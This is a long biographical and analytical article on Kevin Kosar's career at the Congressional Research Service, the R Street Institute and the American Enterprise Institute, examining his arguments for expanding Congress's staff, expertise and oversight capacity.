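# Kevin Kosar's career: from Congressional Research Service analyst to American Enterprise Institute senior fellow

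## How did Kosar come to work for Congress, and why did he leave the Congressional Research Service?

Kevin R. Kosar is an American political scientist who studies the US Congress. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He is best known for arguing that Congress lacks the staff and expertise to make laws, write budgets and oversee the executive branch. In making this argument, he draws on his eleven years at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), from 2003 to 2014.

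CRS is a nonpartisan agency inside the Library of Congress that answers research questions from members of Congress, committees and their staffs. In *Fiscal 2015 Budget Request*, Mazanec (2014), then the agency's director, traced CRS to 1914, when Congress paid the Library to compile indexes and digests of law. Laws passed in 1946 and 1970 turned that small reference unit into a body of policy experts, and the 1970 law gave CRS its present name. The Library of Congress describes CRS staff as shared by all members and committees. The staff write reports and confidential memoranda, give briefings, run seminars and testify at hearings.

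Congress has two other large support agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost. In a 2024 interview with the newsletter Statecraft, Kosar explained that CRS, unlike these agencies, must by law respond to any individual member. GAO opens a study only when a statute or a committee chair calls for one, and CBO works mainly for the budget committees. CRS has about 600 employees, while CBO sought funding to reach 285 in fiscal 2026. Outside think tanks compete with CRS, but many lean left or right, and few will write a confidential memo for one office before a hearing. CRS can also bring together a lawyer, a technologist and a public administration expert within a day, and its older staff remember what Congress tried twenty years ago.

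### Education and first book

Kosar earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Ohio State University in 1993 and a master's in politics at New York University in 1995. He then worked for a charity that brings chess into New York schools and did research for two think tanks, the Manhattan and Hudson Institutes. He finished a doctorate at New York University in 2003 with a dissertation on federal education policy. He has also been a teacher, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, of public policy at New York University and of public administration at Metropolitan College of New York.

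Kosar's first book as sole author, *Failing Grades* (Kosar, 2005), was on the same subject as his dissertation. It called for strong federal action to raise school standards and explained how politics had prevented it. The measurement scholar Gregory Camilli (2006) summarized the argument in a review also titled *Failing grades*. Kosar accepted that American test scores had not fallen over thirty years, but complained that they were low compared with those of other rich countries and that fewer than half the pupils in every state reached the "proficient" mark on the national test. The federal government had responded with compromises. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which ties federal school money to test results, states wrote their own standards and tests, so a state could escape penalties by setting low standards.

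Camilli liked the legislative history best and thought it made the book worth reading, but found the case for standards weaker. Camilli found "precious little evidence" that accountability systems had more than weak effects, though the question still seemed open to Camilli. The review also pointed out that states were already doing several of the things Kosar recommended. Kosar returned to the field with a 42-page booklet, *Ronald Reagan and Education Policy* (2011), in which Kosar argues that Reagan promised to hand schooling back to the states but ended up enlarging the federal role.

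### Eleven years at CRS

Kosar joined CRS in 2003 through the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a two-year federal scheme for people with new graduate degrees. He expected to learn how government worked and then perhaps teach. When CRS offered him a permanent post in 2005, he took it at once.

He covered about half a dozen areas, chiefly the Postal Service, the organisation of government, and government-sponsored enterprises such as the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He took over one of his main reports, *The Quasi Government* (Moe and Kosar, 2005), from an older colleague, Ronald Moe. It surveys bodies that have some legal features of a public agency and some of a private firm. A later edition (Congressional Research Service, 2011) lists the typical features of a government-sponsored enterprise: private owners, a charter from Congress that limits its business, little competition,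 and an implicit federal guarantee of its debts. The usual tools for holding an agency to account, such as the budget and the general management laws, mostly do not apply to these hybrids, and the main issue in the report is whom they answer to. It presents the views of those who welcome hybrids for their flexibility and those who think they weaken democratic control.

His postal work took a similar form. In *The U.S. Postal Service’s Financial Condition*, Kosar (2012) described the finances of an agency that has had to cover its costs from its own revenue since 1971, and compared two rival reform bills. He also wrote memoranda and draft legislation, prepared committees for hearings and testified. By his account, the Senate Homeland Security Committee used one of his postal memoranda only half a year after he started the job.

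### The 2015 essay

Kosar resigned in October 2014 to join the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, and explained why in the *Washington Monthly* the following January. His essay opens with a phone call from a congressional aide with a law degree who wanted help answering a constituent. The constituent had read that the Postal Service was stockpiling ammunition. (It was buying bullets for postal inspectors, who are police officers.) Kosar did not mind one such call, but he got them repeatedly, and they took up time that analysts had once spent writing long studies on their own initiative. He wrote that a CRS analyst might answer 200 or 300 requests a year, and that he answered 660 in one year.

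One cause, he said, was that the internet had made it easy for voters to write to their representatives about anything, and young, inexperienced aides passed the questions on to CRS. The other was that CRS had shrunk from 730 employees to 600 in a decade. In his own section, four of thirteen researchers retired, and there was not enough money to replace them all.

The agency's records support part of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2006* lists 729 authorised full-time posts, almost exactly Kosar's starting figure, although the agency had 710 staff in late 2005. Some of the fall in staff had little to do with research. In 2006 the agency abolished 59 support jobs in production, technical and audio-visual work, saying this would free money for analysts. Funding did lag behind inflation. CRS had $99.9 million to spend in fiscal 2006 and $105.35 million in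 fiscal 2014 (Congressional Research Service, 2015), a rise of about 5 percent.

CRS gave Congress 61,500 custom responses in 2014, according to the same report, or roughly a hundred per employee. Since many employees are managers or support staff, 200 or more per analyst is believable. Kosar's own account is the only evidence for his personal record of 660. It is also the only evidence for the larger claim that constituent questions were crowding out policy research, because CRS sorts its responses by format (memo, briefing, telephone call, email) and not by who first asked the question.

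Kosar also felt less and less free to write what he thought. Until 2006, he says, CRS encouraged analysts to publish outside. His own *Failing Grades* supports this, since it took a side in a live political dispute and its publisher identified him as a CRS analyst. Then Louis Fisher, the agency's senior specialist in the separation of powers, talked to a reporter about how poorly the law protected whistleblowers. Someone in Congress complained, Kosar writes, and CRS moved Fisher out. Managers restricted contact with the press, barred staff from giving reports to anyone outside Congress, and constantly warned them against anything that might look partisan. The managers had reason to be nervous, since Congress had abolished another of its support agencies, the Office of Technology Assessment, a decade before.

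*Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*, a February 2006 newspaper account preserved by the History News Network, gives management's side. Fisher's supervisor had written to him that readers of the interview would no longer presume his work was balanced. Senior officials denied punishing him and said they were protecting the agency's reputation for objectivity. The Library transferred him the next month.

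Fisher dates the turning point earlier, to January 2004. In *Statement by Louis Fisher*, Fisher (2019) told a House committee that the director admonished him that month over an article on Congress and the Iraq war, and that managers began requiring "neutrality" of analysts. He said he had not heard that word applied to CRS policy in 33 years there. If he is right, the tightening began while Kosar was still a trainee, during the years Kosar remembers as open. The two men agree on the direction of the change, but it was probably more gradual than the essay suggests.

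Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, then rebuked CRS for its work on the Bush administration's domestic spying. Kosar summarizes the message as "Shut up." According to the 2006 newspaper account, Hoekstra objected that CRS was judging a sensitive matter "on which it had no firsthand knowledge." In 2009 the agency dismissed a division chief, the former Guantánamo prosecutor Morris Davis, over an op-ed about military commissions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* reports that the Library's general counsel thought Davis had broken with CRS norms by entering a public controversy, even as a private citizen.

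The dispute Kosar calls "particularly ugly" came in 2012. Thomas Hungerford, a CRS economist, compared top tax rates since 1945 with economic performance. He found that cuts in those rates had "little association" with saving, investment or productivity growth, but appeared to be associated with a growing concentration of income at the top (quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio, 2012). Republicans objected and CRS withdrew the paper. Sander Levin, a senior Democrat on the House tax committee, protested that the agency had given in to political pressure. The Tax Foundation's *CRS Pulls Disputed Report on Taxes and Economic Growth* (2012) criticized the study on technical grounds, calling its methods too flawed for any academic journal and noting that nothing at all was associated with growth under those methods.

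Kosar's essay doesn't mention that CRS reissued the paper in December with a fuller account of its methods and the same finding. A spokeswoman told Clark (2012), in *CRS Works on Its Word Choice*, that careful wording and a "balanced tone" were part of objective analysis. The Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *CRS Report Reconfirms* (2012) quoted the new version's conclusion that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a clear relationship between the top tax rate and growth. So CRS initially yielded to pressure but then stood by its economist, a somewhat better record than Kosar's essay suggests.

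The most serious charge, and the hardest to check, concerns the effect on everyday writing. Kosar says managers for a time told analysts to call a report's closing section "observations" instead of "conclusion," and that analysts padded their work with caveats that one colleague called "weasel words." Only Kosar describes the rule about headings, and it cannot have held throughout his time, because an undated edition of *The Quasi Government*, the report on hybrid bodies that he revised after Moe retired, ends with a section headed "Conclusion." Fisher and the president of the CRS staff union also made the broader complaint. The union president told the House in 2019 that managers' fear of objections from members was overriding expert judgment, and that authors were scaling back ambitious work before anyone asked them to. That testimony appears in *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*,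 published in 2026 by First Branch Forecast, a newsletter on Congress.

The clampdown led Kosar to turn more of his outside writing to whiskey, a subject unlikely to offend a committee chair. The subject wasn't new to him, since he had run a drinks website before he worked for Congress. *Whiskey: A Global History* appeared in 2010 and *Moonshine: A Global History* in 2017, after he had left the Congressional Research Service. He also continued some work on public affairs, publishing the Reagan booklet in 2011 and serving as a contributing editor of *Public Administration Review* from 2009 to 2011.

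His last reason for leaving had more to do with Congress than with CRS. After dozens of reports and memoranda, the Postal Service was still broke, and Congress had not reformed Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. He wrote that there is little demand for the agency's best work when hardly any legislation can pass.

He said he was not bitter and might have stayed another decade without the think tank's offer. CRS lost only 5.3 percent of its staff in fiscal 2014, mostly to retirement, and 19 of the 21 departing employees who gave exit interviews said they would recommend CRS to others.

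### His proposals for CRS

Kosar wanted CRS to keep handling constituent questions, with Congress paying for more reference librarians and research assistants to do it. He also wanted Congress to rewrite the agency's charter, the 1970 statute, to describe the work CRS really did. For example, the statute required CRS to draw up lists of issues for Congress to examine. The lists took great effort, and Congress mostly ignored them.

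One of these changes had begun before he resigned. Mazanec told the Senate in April 2014 that CRS was recruiting research assistants so that analysts could concentrate on harder questions, and the agency hired nine that year. But when CRS requested 18 more policy and data staff for fiscal 2017, the House bill funded none of them, according to two Democrats quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The agency's current director, Karen Donfried, sees constituent work as less of a distraction than Kosar does. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, from June 2026, she counts it among the duties CRS exists to support and urges members to "go to CRS first."

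By 2023 Kosar was putting more emphasis on senior experts. In *Responses to Questions for the Record*, Kosar (2023) asked Congress to require CRS to hire a corps of senior specialists and to make service to committees its first priority in the statute, with CRS experts working inside committees for extended periods. According to Fisher, the number of senior specialists fell from 18 in 1988 to two in 2019.

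The most contentious proposal concerns tenure. CRS employees are effectively secure for life after one year. Kosar would instead give new hires two years' probation, then a ten-year renewable contract. In 2015 he presented this as a way to remove people who no longer contributed. In the Statecraft interview he described it more gently, as a way to limit burnout and move posts to new subjects. He recalled that CRS had lacked health experts when the Affordable Care Act arrived. Friends at the agency worry that managers would use the contracts to fire people. He replies that no sensible manager would throw away nine years of knowledge. But his own essay gives reason to fear for an analyst whose contract comes up just after a report has angered a powerful member, and his reply doesn't address that case.

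Kosar also suggests less dramatic changes. A CRS draft passes through a section head, a division review and an agency review, then goes to a copy editor if time allows. Few of the reviewers before the copy editor have any training as editors, and Kosar would put professional editors in those positions. The quality assurance editors CRS hired in 2006 did not fill that role, since their job was to check formatting, graphics and links. He would also break up the American Law Division and move its lawyers into the research divisions, so that a member with a question about both policy and law gets one answer faster.

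He would also take CRS out of the Library of Congress, because its hiring and computer systems depend on the Library's, and give it something like GAO's power to obtain files. The 1970 statute lets CRS experts request agency records when they work for a committee. Otherwise, he says, an analyst goes "hat in hand." CRS largely came to agree with him on access to records. *Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen* (Newlen, 2024), the interim director's testimony to a House subcommittee, set out a need for stronger authority to get federal data.

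In the 2023 answers, Kosar named the agency's leadership as the biggest obstacle to change. That year he also wrote in The Hill's *It's time for Congress to help the Congressional Research Service* that more than a third of CRS employees had quit in the past decade, not counting retirements. In fiscal 2014, 32 permanent employees left, ten of them for reasons other than retirement. At that rate, CRS would lose about a sixth of its staff over ten years to departures other than retirements, so most of the resignations Kosar described probably came after his own. The Librarian of Congress replaced Mazanec in the summer of 2023.

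## What did he build at the R Street Institute?

The R Street Institute argues for free markets and "limited, effective government." Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded it in June 2012, and it accepts no government funding, according to its *About R Street*. Kosar joined in October 2014 as a senior fellow and director of its new governance project. *R Street welcomes Kevin Kosar as senior fellow and governance project director* (R Street Institute, 2014) lists his topics as the budget process, oversight of the executive branch, and "democratic dysfunction in governance from a conservative point of view."

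Kosar's website dates his promotion to vice president of policy to April 2017. In 2019 he moved to research partnerships, where he managed R Street's work with outside scholars and started new policy programmes. One line on the site lists him as "President" of research partnerships, but R Street's profile of him and his March 2020 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Congressional Research Service House Testimony* (Kosar, 2020), both list him as vice president. He left for the American Enterprise Institute in September 2020.

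Foundations paid for much of this work. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2014) records a $250,000 grant to launch a project on how Congress operates. The grant was awarded a month before R Street announced Kosar's appointment, so the project was planned before he arrived. Hewlett's grant records show five more awards, in 2015, 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2020, which bring the total to about $4.1 million.

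Kosar's own list of recent grants covers only 2019 onwards:

| Funder | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | $1,500,000 | 2020–2022 |
| Democracy Fund | $1,150,000 | 2019–2021 |
| Secure Democracy | $100,000 | 2020 |
| Charles Koch Institute | $77,800 | 2020 |
| Charles Koch Institute | $23,500 | 2019 |

Hewlett gave the grant to R Street, not Kosar personally, and he left about six months into its two-year term. Not all of his funders shared R Street's politics. The Democracy Fund also supports the Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive law firm and think tank.

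### The working group

Although R Street favors small government, Kosar argued there for more congressional staff. He reasoned that federal agencies make more policy on their own when Congress has too few people to watch them. Lee Drutman, a senior fellow at the more liberal think tank New America, had reached a similar view out of concern about lobbyists. Congressional aides work such long hours on so many subjects that they rely on people outside Congress for expertise. Drutman advised anyone who disliked that influence to spend more on Congress.

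The two men swapped tweets and then met for coffee, they told Roll Call for *Group Strives to 'Make Congress Great Again'*. An R Street event in October 2015 on restoring Congress had drawn more than a hundred people, which suggested that the subject had an audience. They launched the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group the following spring. More than 50 people came to the first lunchtime meeting, in a House office building on 18 May 2016, to hear Dave Brat, a Virginia Republican, and John Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat. Kosar said they picked speakers from opposite ends of the political spectrum to show that the group would stay nonpartisan.

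After that the group met monthly and was open to Hill staff, academics and anyone else interested. At a session on regulation in early 2017, Kosar, Drutman and two other think tank scholars gave short presentations before Republican and Democratic aides argued about how Congress could steer the agencies. Roll Call's reporter had to promise not to quote the aides, so that they could speak freely. The organisers handed out red hats reading "Make Congress Great Again." Kosar also bought a web address, LegBranch.org, where scholars and practitioners posted articles about Congress. Its blog had about 450 subscribers by then.

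"We're not pushing a set of solutions," Kosar told Roll Call. He wanted to start "a social movement on the Hill itself," and that goal makes the group's effect hard to measure. He called a slight rise in Congress's own funding for fiscal 2016 "shoots of green," but that fiscal year began more than seven months before the group first met. Drutman said the question of whether Congress would use more power responsibly kept coming up at the meetings.

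### The campaign to publish CRS reports

CRS writes confidential memoranda in response to requests from individual offices, and it posts its reports on an internal website for everyone in Congress. Until 2018, a restriction in a 1954 spending law barred CRS from publishing the reports itself, but any member or committee could release one. A lobbyist could ask a friend on Capitol Hill for a report or buy it from a subscription service, while everyone else had to search for a copy online. *Give public access to Congressional Research Service reports*, a coalition letter from the R Street Institute, cited a Google search that returned more than 27,000 reports, with no way to tell which were up to date.

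CRS managers had resisted publication for years. In a 2007 memorandum obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's director gave three reasons. Publication might interfere with communication between members and their constituents. Courts might stop regarding CRS analysts as congressional staff, and the analysts could then lose the protection of the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields legislative work from the courts. Analysts might also start writing for the public instead of for Congress. CRS later raised concerns about copyright claims, extra inquiries and a shift from reports to confidential memoranda.

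The coalition letter listed as its contacts Kosar and Daniel Schuman, a former CRS attorney who worked at the progressive group Demand Progress. It answered CRS point by point, but most of its answers relied on the fact that Congress had been releasing reports for decades without these harms. For example, no court had ever forced an analyst to testify about work for Congress. The coalition proposed a disclaimer like GAO's to address the copyright concern, and a protective clause that Stan Brand, a former House counsel, had drafted for an earlier bill to address the constitutional one.

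In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations* (Kosar, 2017), Kosar argued that it was unfair for lobbyists to get CRS reports more easily than the taxpayers who gave CRS $106 million a year. He also criticized a 2015 memorandum that CRS leaders had shown to legislators. It listed the dangers of publishing the reports and none of the benefits, although CRS rules require analysts to weigh both. Kosar, who had reviewed reports as an acting research manager, said the memo would never have passed review if an analyst had written it.

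Kosar told the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that analysts had little to fear from publicity. A byline helps congressional aides find the right expert, he said, and analysts delete the occasional angry email. He added that four stages of review had already "scrubbed" the reports of "anything that might offend anyone." That argument is a little awkward for Kosar, who had complained about that kind of caution in his 2015 essay.

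Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat on the House spending committee, had a more practical objection. She said in 2016 that Congress relies on CRS for "quick and dirty analysis that is sometimes not perfect," and that writing for the public would slow that work down. The coalition replied that analysts already expected their reports to leak, and that CRS had not identified any loss of quality in a decade of patchy access. That reply is fair, though the possibility of a leak puts somewhat less pressure on analysts than immediate publication on a government website. Some of the caution certainly had other causes. Government Executive's *Long-Proprietary Congressional Research Reports Will Now Be Made Public* (2018) quotes a letter from January 2018, before the law changed, in which current and former analysts complained that CRS had become too averse to risk.

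Congress ordered the publication of CRS reports in a spending law that President Trump signed on 23 March 2018. According to the text in First Branch Forecast's *Transparency Provisions Inside the FY18 Appropriations Law* (2018), the Library of Congress must post the reports on a free, searchable site that allows bulk downloads. The law keeps confidential work private and lets the CRS director remove authors' names. It also contains a clause very close to Brand's and a copyright notice much like GAO's. Kosar had asked for the Government Publishing Office to publish the reports, but Congress gave the job to the Library of Congress, CRS's parent body.

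Kosar also joined the campaign late. Senators John McCain and Patrick Leahy had introduced a bill to release the reports two decades earlier, according to Demand Progress' *Congressional Research Service (CRS) Reports To Become Publicly Available* (2018). Schuman had helped coordinate the outside groups for nine years, and Kosar had "recently joined" him. Representative Mike Quigley forced a committee vote that showed who supported the change, and Kevin Yoder and Tim Ryan, who led the House subcommittee, held a hearing and put the measure in their bill. Josh Tauberer built EveryCRSReport.com, which posted thousands of reports to show Congress how to do it. R Street claimed in *Omnibus provision expands public access to non-confidential CRS reports* to have "helped spearhead" the campaign. Kosar's own description in 2020, that he "joined others," is more accurate. He brought inside knowledge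 and the support of former CRS colleagues, 24 of whom signed a 2017 letter with him. That probably made management's warnings less persuasive, but there is no evidence that it decided the outcome.

Kosar did not trust CRS to carry out the law promptly. In *Written testimony of Kevin R. Kosar* (2018), dated 17 April, he urged the House subcommittee to question CRS and the Library every 30 days until 21 June, the deadline for CRS to hand over the reports, and to post their answers online. He also asked the subcommittee to look into CRS's management. He said managers had shared only part of a survey showing that staff were unhappy, and had punished an attorney for sounding too conclusive about climate science. He also said the agency was "hemorrhaging talent" and had 14 open positions. Those openings were only about 2 percent of an agency of about 600 people, so the departures of senior managers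 he listed are better evidence of trouble.

His distrust turned out to be partly justified. The Library opened its site on 18 September 2018, one day before the final deadline, with about 600 reports (Chappellet-Lanier, 2018, *Library of Congress launches awaited public-facing CRS reports website*). The reports went back only to the start of that year. Schuman told The Washington Times (2018) that this was "a fifth to a tenth" of what the law required. In May 2022, Quigley said in *Public Access to Congressional Research Service Reports* (2022) that CRS now made "many" reports available, but he was still asking for all the non-confidential ones. Part of the gap exists because the law exempts older reports that were no longer on CRS's internal site when it took effect.

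The Federation of American Scientists (2018), which had posted CRS reports for years, pointed out that most were already online, so the law gave the public less new access than it would have earlier. Readers mainly gained an official source of current copies.

### CRS and oversight

In *The Atrophying of the Congressional Research Service's Role in Supporting Committee Oversight* (Kosar, 2018), a law review article, Kosar also argued that Congress had built CRS to help committees investigate and direct the executive branch, but that it had become "a help desk" for individual offices.

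He gives three examples of the older role. In the 1950s Charles Quattlebaum and two colleagues worked with the House education committee on a nearly 200-page study of student aid. State governments and foreign education ministries answered their questions because a committee was asking, and the study informed the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Harold Relyea, also of CRS, worked with one House subcommittee for about twenty years. Louis Fisher, the separation-of-powers specialist whom CRS later moved out, spent seven months as research director for the House committee investigating the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran.

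Kosar blamed Congress for most of the decline. After Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections, they cut committee staff. Either party could now win either chamber at any election, so both had more reason to use hearings to attack each other and less reason to commission a long joint study. CRS managers, afraid of seeming to help one side, lent staff to committees for as short a time as possible. The agency's budget had also fallen behind inflation. But Kosar wrote that CRS also harmed itself by giving senior specialist positions to managers who seldom worked with Congress.

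The paper is weaker on how far things have changed. Kosar noted that CRS handled about 52,000 of its 62,000 requests in fiscal 2016 by email or telephone, and took this as a sign that the questions were rudimentary. But an analyst can answer a hard question by phone, and Kosar had no matching figure for the 1970s or 1980s. He also didn't count long committee projects then and now. His evidence for the decline comes largely from agency reports, his own experience and the recollections of retired colleagues, who knew the work firsthand but might remember the best projects most clearly.

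Kosar proposed that CRS start with the less polarized committees, offer the majority and minority several months of shared help on a subject both cared about, and then ask Congress for money to hire senior specialists in those subjects. "CRS does not have to passively accept this fate," he told the Federation of American Scientists for the 2018 paper *Reviving the Role of CRS in Congressional Oversight*. A House subcommittee asked him about the paper in 2023.

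### A regulation office for Congress

Kosar's most ambitious proposal at R Street was a new support agency for Congress. He and Philip Wallach, then at the Brookings Institution, argued for it in *The Case for a Congressional Regulation Office* (Wallach and Kosar, 2016), published in the fall issue of *National Affairs*.

Wallach and Kosar began with a 2007 law that required refiners to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from plant waste. Congress hoped the demand would create an industry. The target for 2012 was 500 million gallons. The Environmental Protection Agency expected only about 10 million, and actual output was barely above zero, yet refiners had to buy waivers based on the 10 million figure. The refiners won in court in 2013, but the agency kept its forecasting method and Congress did not change the law. Wallach and Kosar thought Congress typically sets a bold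 target, leaves the details to an agency and then complains about the result, partly because it cannot work out for itself what effects its laws have.

The new office would have two main jobs. It would estimate the costs and benefits of about a hundred significant rules a year, while the agencies were making their own estimates. The White House already has an office that reviews rules, but it answers to the president. The congressional office would post its findings, send them to the relevant committee and file them as a public comment, which would oblige the agency to respond. It would also check how existing rules had worked in practice, including in fields such as food safety where several agencies regulate the same thing. Wallach and Kosar's long-term guide for the office's size was the Congressional Budget Office, which then had about 235 employees and a budget of about $45 million a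 year.

Kosar made the office part of a larger plan in *Reasserting Congress in Regulatory Policy* (Kosar, 2017), his chapter in *Unleashing Opportunity*, a *National Affairs* volume on the administrative state. National Affairs' *Innovation Policy Book Now Available* lists Adam White and Oren Cass as the other authors. Kosar wanted new laws to make rules expire after perhaps ten years unless agencies justified them again, a commission to choose old rules for Congress to repeal in a single vote, and a yearly cap on the costs that agencies could impose through regulation. He also backed a version of the REINS Act, a bill that would require both chambers to approve any rule with an economic effect above $100 million before it came into force.

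The REINS Act shows why he thought Congress needed more staff first. Agencies issue 80 to 100 rules a year that would need a vote under the act, while Congress passes only about 50 significant laws. Critics said Congress could not cope with the extra votes and would block agencies from doing their jobs. Wallach and Kosar took the criticism seriously and suggested limiting the number of rules that needed a vote and having the new office explain the choices in each one.

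Kosar's claim that his reforms would pay for themselves by stopping one major rule a year is harder to accept. Much of the cost of a rule falls on businesses, not the Treasury. Stopping the rule also gives up any benefits it would have had, which an office that weighed costs against benefits would have to count too.

Kosar also notes in the chapter that legislators may not want to know more about agencies' work, since they can take credit when an agency does a job well and denounce the bureaucrats when it does not. He and Wallach therefore wanted the office's findings to force some action. A bad score might require a committee to publish a proposed fix within months, or let any member bring a repeal bill under fast-track rules. They were warier of letting the office's cost-benefit test decide whether a rule was legal, since that much power could provoke retaliation. Congress had abolished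 the Office of Technology Assessment after that office gained a reputation for leaning Democratic.

A column in The Wall Street Journal called the office "a big step forward," although its author was a Brookings colleague of Wallach's. Congress had considered a similar body in the 1990s. GAO has studied a possible Congressional Office of Regulatory Review at the request of members, according to The Regulatory Review's *Modernizing Congressional Oversight of Agency Rulemaking*. Congress had still not created the office by March 2024, when Kosar (2024) argued for it again.

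## What do his books and his work at the American Enterprise Institute argue about Congress?

The regulation office was one part of Kosar's case for a larger and more experienced congressional staff. *How to strengthen Congress* (Kosar, 2015), an essay in *National Affairs*, made that case by describing Congress's problems and proposing a long list of solutions. In January 2020 he described the problems again, with fuller figures, to the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress.

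### The capacity argument

The Constitution gives Congress all federal lawmaking power and control over federal money. Kosar describes Congress as a principal and the executive branch as the agent that carries out its instructions. That works only if Congress knows what the executive is doing. In 1900 a legislator could roughly grasp the whole government, which had eight departments and 230,000 employees, more than half of them in the Post Office. By 2015 the executive branch had 4.1 million civilian and military employees and a budget of $3.9 trillion, and the laws on agriculture alone ran to 2,000 pages. Most members of both chambers had served eight years or less, and members spent only about a third of their time on policymaking and oversight.

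Some of Kosar's figures exaggerate the growth of the federal government. He wrote in 2015 that federal spending was ten times larger than in 1975, and told the committee in 2020 that it had risen sevenfold in four decades. Neither figure adjusts for inflation, although he used constant dollars to show that Congress's own budget had shrunk since 2010. He acknowledged in the essay that the federal workforce was about as big as in 1960, but the number of programmes, rules and contractors had grown. Ten agencies, for example, ran 82 separate programmes to improve teaching.

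Meanwhile Congress cut its own staff. Kosar gave the committee these counts, which come from a Brookings Institution data series covering 1981 to 2015:

| Staff | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate, total | 15,321 (1991) | 12,436 (2015) | −19% |
| House members' personal offices | 7,606 (1983) | 6,030 (2015) | −21% |
| House committees | 2,321 (1991) | 1,164 (2015) | −50% |
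| House leadership offices | 127 | 201 | +58% |
| Senate leadership offices | 106 | 173 | +63% |
| Support agencies | 6,379 | 3,833 | −40% |

The loss of committee staff worried Kosar most, because committees draft most policy and question the agencies. The two homeland security committees had about 133 policy aides between them to watch more than 240,000 employees of the Department of Homeland Security and 500,000 postal workers, among other duties.

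The first three rows start from peak years, and the series stops in 2015. Roll Call's *A bigger, bolder Congress?* (2024) reports a later count that shows a smaller decline. Satya Thallam, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a House committee that the chamber's staff was 3 percent below its 1984 level of 9,556. Kosar's three House figures for 2015 add up to about 7,400. If the two counts cover the same jobs, the House regained most of its lost staff within nine years. In *Upgrading Congress to Meet the Demands of the 21st Century* (Kosar, 2026), Kosar cites an earlier study for a narrower claim, that the House has fewer committee staff and support agency employees to draw on than in the 1980s.

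Kosar argues that unelected officials and lobbyists gain when Congress cannot judge for itself. Lobbying is an industry of nearly $3.5 billion a year, about as much as Congress spends on both chambers and their support agencies, and about 40 percent of lobbyists once worked as congressional staff. These figures don't measure how often lobbyists get their way. Kosar and four co-authors studied that question in an experiment with 436 congressional staffers, published in 2023. In the abstract, on James Madison University's page for *Congress Overwhelmed*, they write that it "remains unclear" how donors' and companies' better access turns into influence, because researchers cannot observe the meetings.

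In 2015, Kosar proposed that members of Congress work in Washington five days a week for three weeks out of every five. He wanted more policy staff in their offices, better pay for committee staff, and fewer committee assignments for senators, some of whom sat on seven committees. The Congressional Budget Office, which then had 250 employees, would grow until it could estimate the cost of every bill, and the Congressional Research Service would also get more staff. Because about half of inspectors general were appointed by the heads of the agencies they investigated, Kosar wanted all of them to need Senate approval and to send their budget requests directly to Congress.

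Kosar also wanted a smaller executive branch for Congress to oversee. He backed spending caps that exempted Congress's support agencies and the inspectors general, and commissions that would pick failed programmes for Congress to abolish in a single vote. These proposals helped him make the case to conservatives for a bigger congressional payroll. A commentary that R Street reposted as *The growing conservative case for strengthening Congress* welcomed the essay as "another strong conservative case" for a more assertive Congress.

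### *Congress Overwhelmed*

Kosar developed the argument with Drutman, his partner in the working group, and the political scientist Timothy LaPira. Their edited book, *Congress Overwhelmed* (University of Chicago Press, 2020), defines congressional capacity as the people and physical resources Congress needs to solve public problems by making laws, budgeting, holding hearings and overseeing agencies. Kosar told the modernization committee that capacity includes procedures, such as how a bill reaches the floor. This broad definition makes the argument harder to test, because almost any failure of Congress can count as a lack of capacity. Kosar limits it somewhat by treating party polarization and the priorities of congressional leaders as separate causes.

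One chapter, by Alexander Furnas and colleagues, reports that about two-thirds of congressional staff surveyed in 2017 intended to leave Capitol Hill within five years, which Kosar attributes to low pay and hard conditions. A single survey cannot show whether turnover has worsened, and some who plan to leave will stay. But the result fits other evidence of inexperience. For example, the median employee of the House Homeland Security Committee had been there 3.4 years. Kosar wrote in 2026 that capacity is inadequate "by all accounts," but only half of the senior staff in the 2024 survey he cites said so.

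*Congress Overwhelmed* also offers a theory of how Congress changes. According to a review by Manosevitz, an intelligence officer, in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, the book sorts Congresses by how many resources they have and whether party leaders or committees hold power. The editors expected power to move back towards committees. Manosevitz called the framework intriguing and gave the book three out of four "trench coats," but he raised a problem from the history of his own field. In the 1950s and 1960s, a few powerful chairmen controlled oversight of the CIA. They chose who served on the subcommittees and routinely kept intelligence from the foreign affairs committees. If committees grow strong again, Manosevitz wrote, their chairs will decide how to use any new resources, and for what purposes.

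### Do legislators want more expertise?

Manosevitz's point leads to a more general objection, which is that members of Congress might put additional staff to work on press releases. Legislators want to win elections, and voters seldom reward careful oversight of an agency they have never heard of.

Kosar's own figures give this objection some support. Party leaders' staffs grew by more than half while House committees lost half of theirs. Members' offices moved staff into communications and constituent service, and even aides hired for policy often did communications work. Congress sets its own budget, so it made these choices itself. Kosar wrote in 2015 that legislators often hand decisions to agencies to avoid political fights, and hiring more analysts would not remove that temptation.

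His fullest reply is a September 2026 report written with Scott Warren, *Congress Is Struggling to Govern. Are Electoral Incentives to Blame?* Kosar and Warren reviewed decades of research and concluded that constant campaigning, expensive races, unrepresentative primary electorates and close fights for control of each chamber push members towards fundraising, symbolic gestures and party loyalty. They saw merit in changing primaries. But they found that researchers don't know how far elections shape everything legislators do, and they treated electoral incentives as one of several causes of Congress's poor performance.

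That position is reasonable, but it weakens any claim that more staff alone would repair Congress. The best evidence that staff matter in their own right is research Kosar cited in 2020, which found that members with more experienced aides tend to be more effective lawmakers. But this could be because effective members attract better aides.

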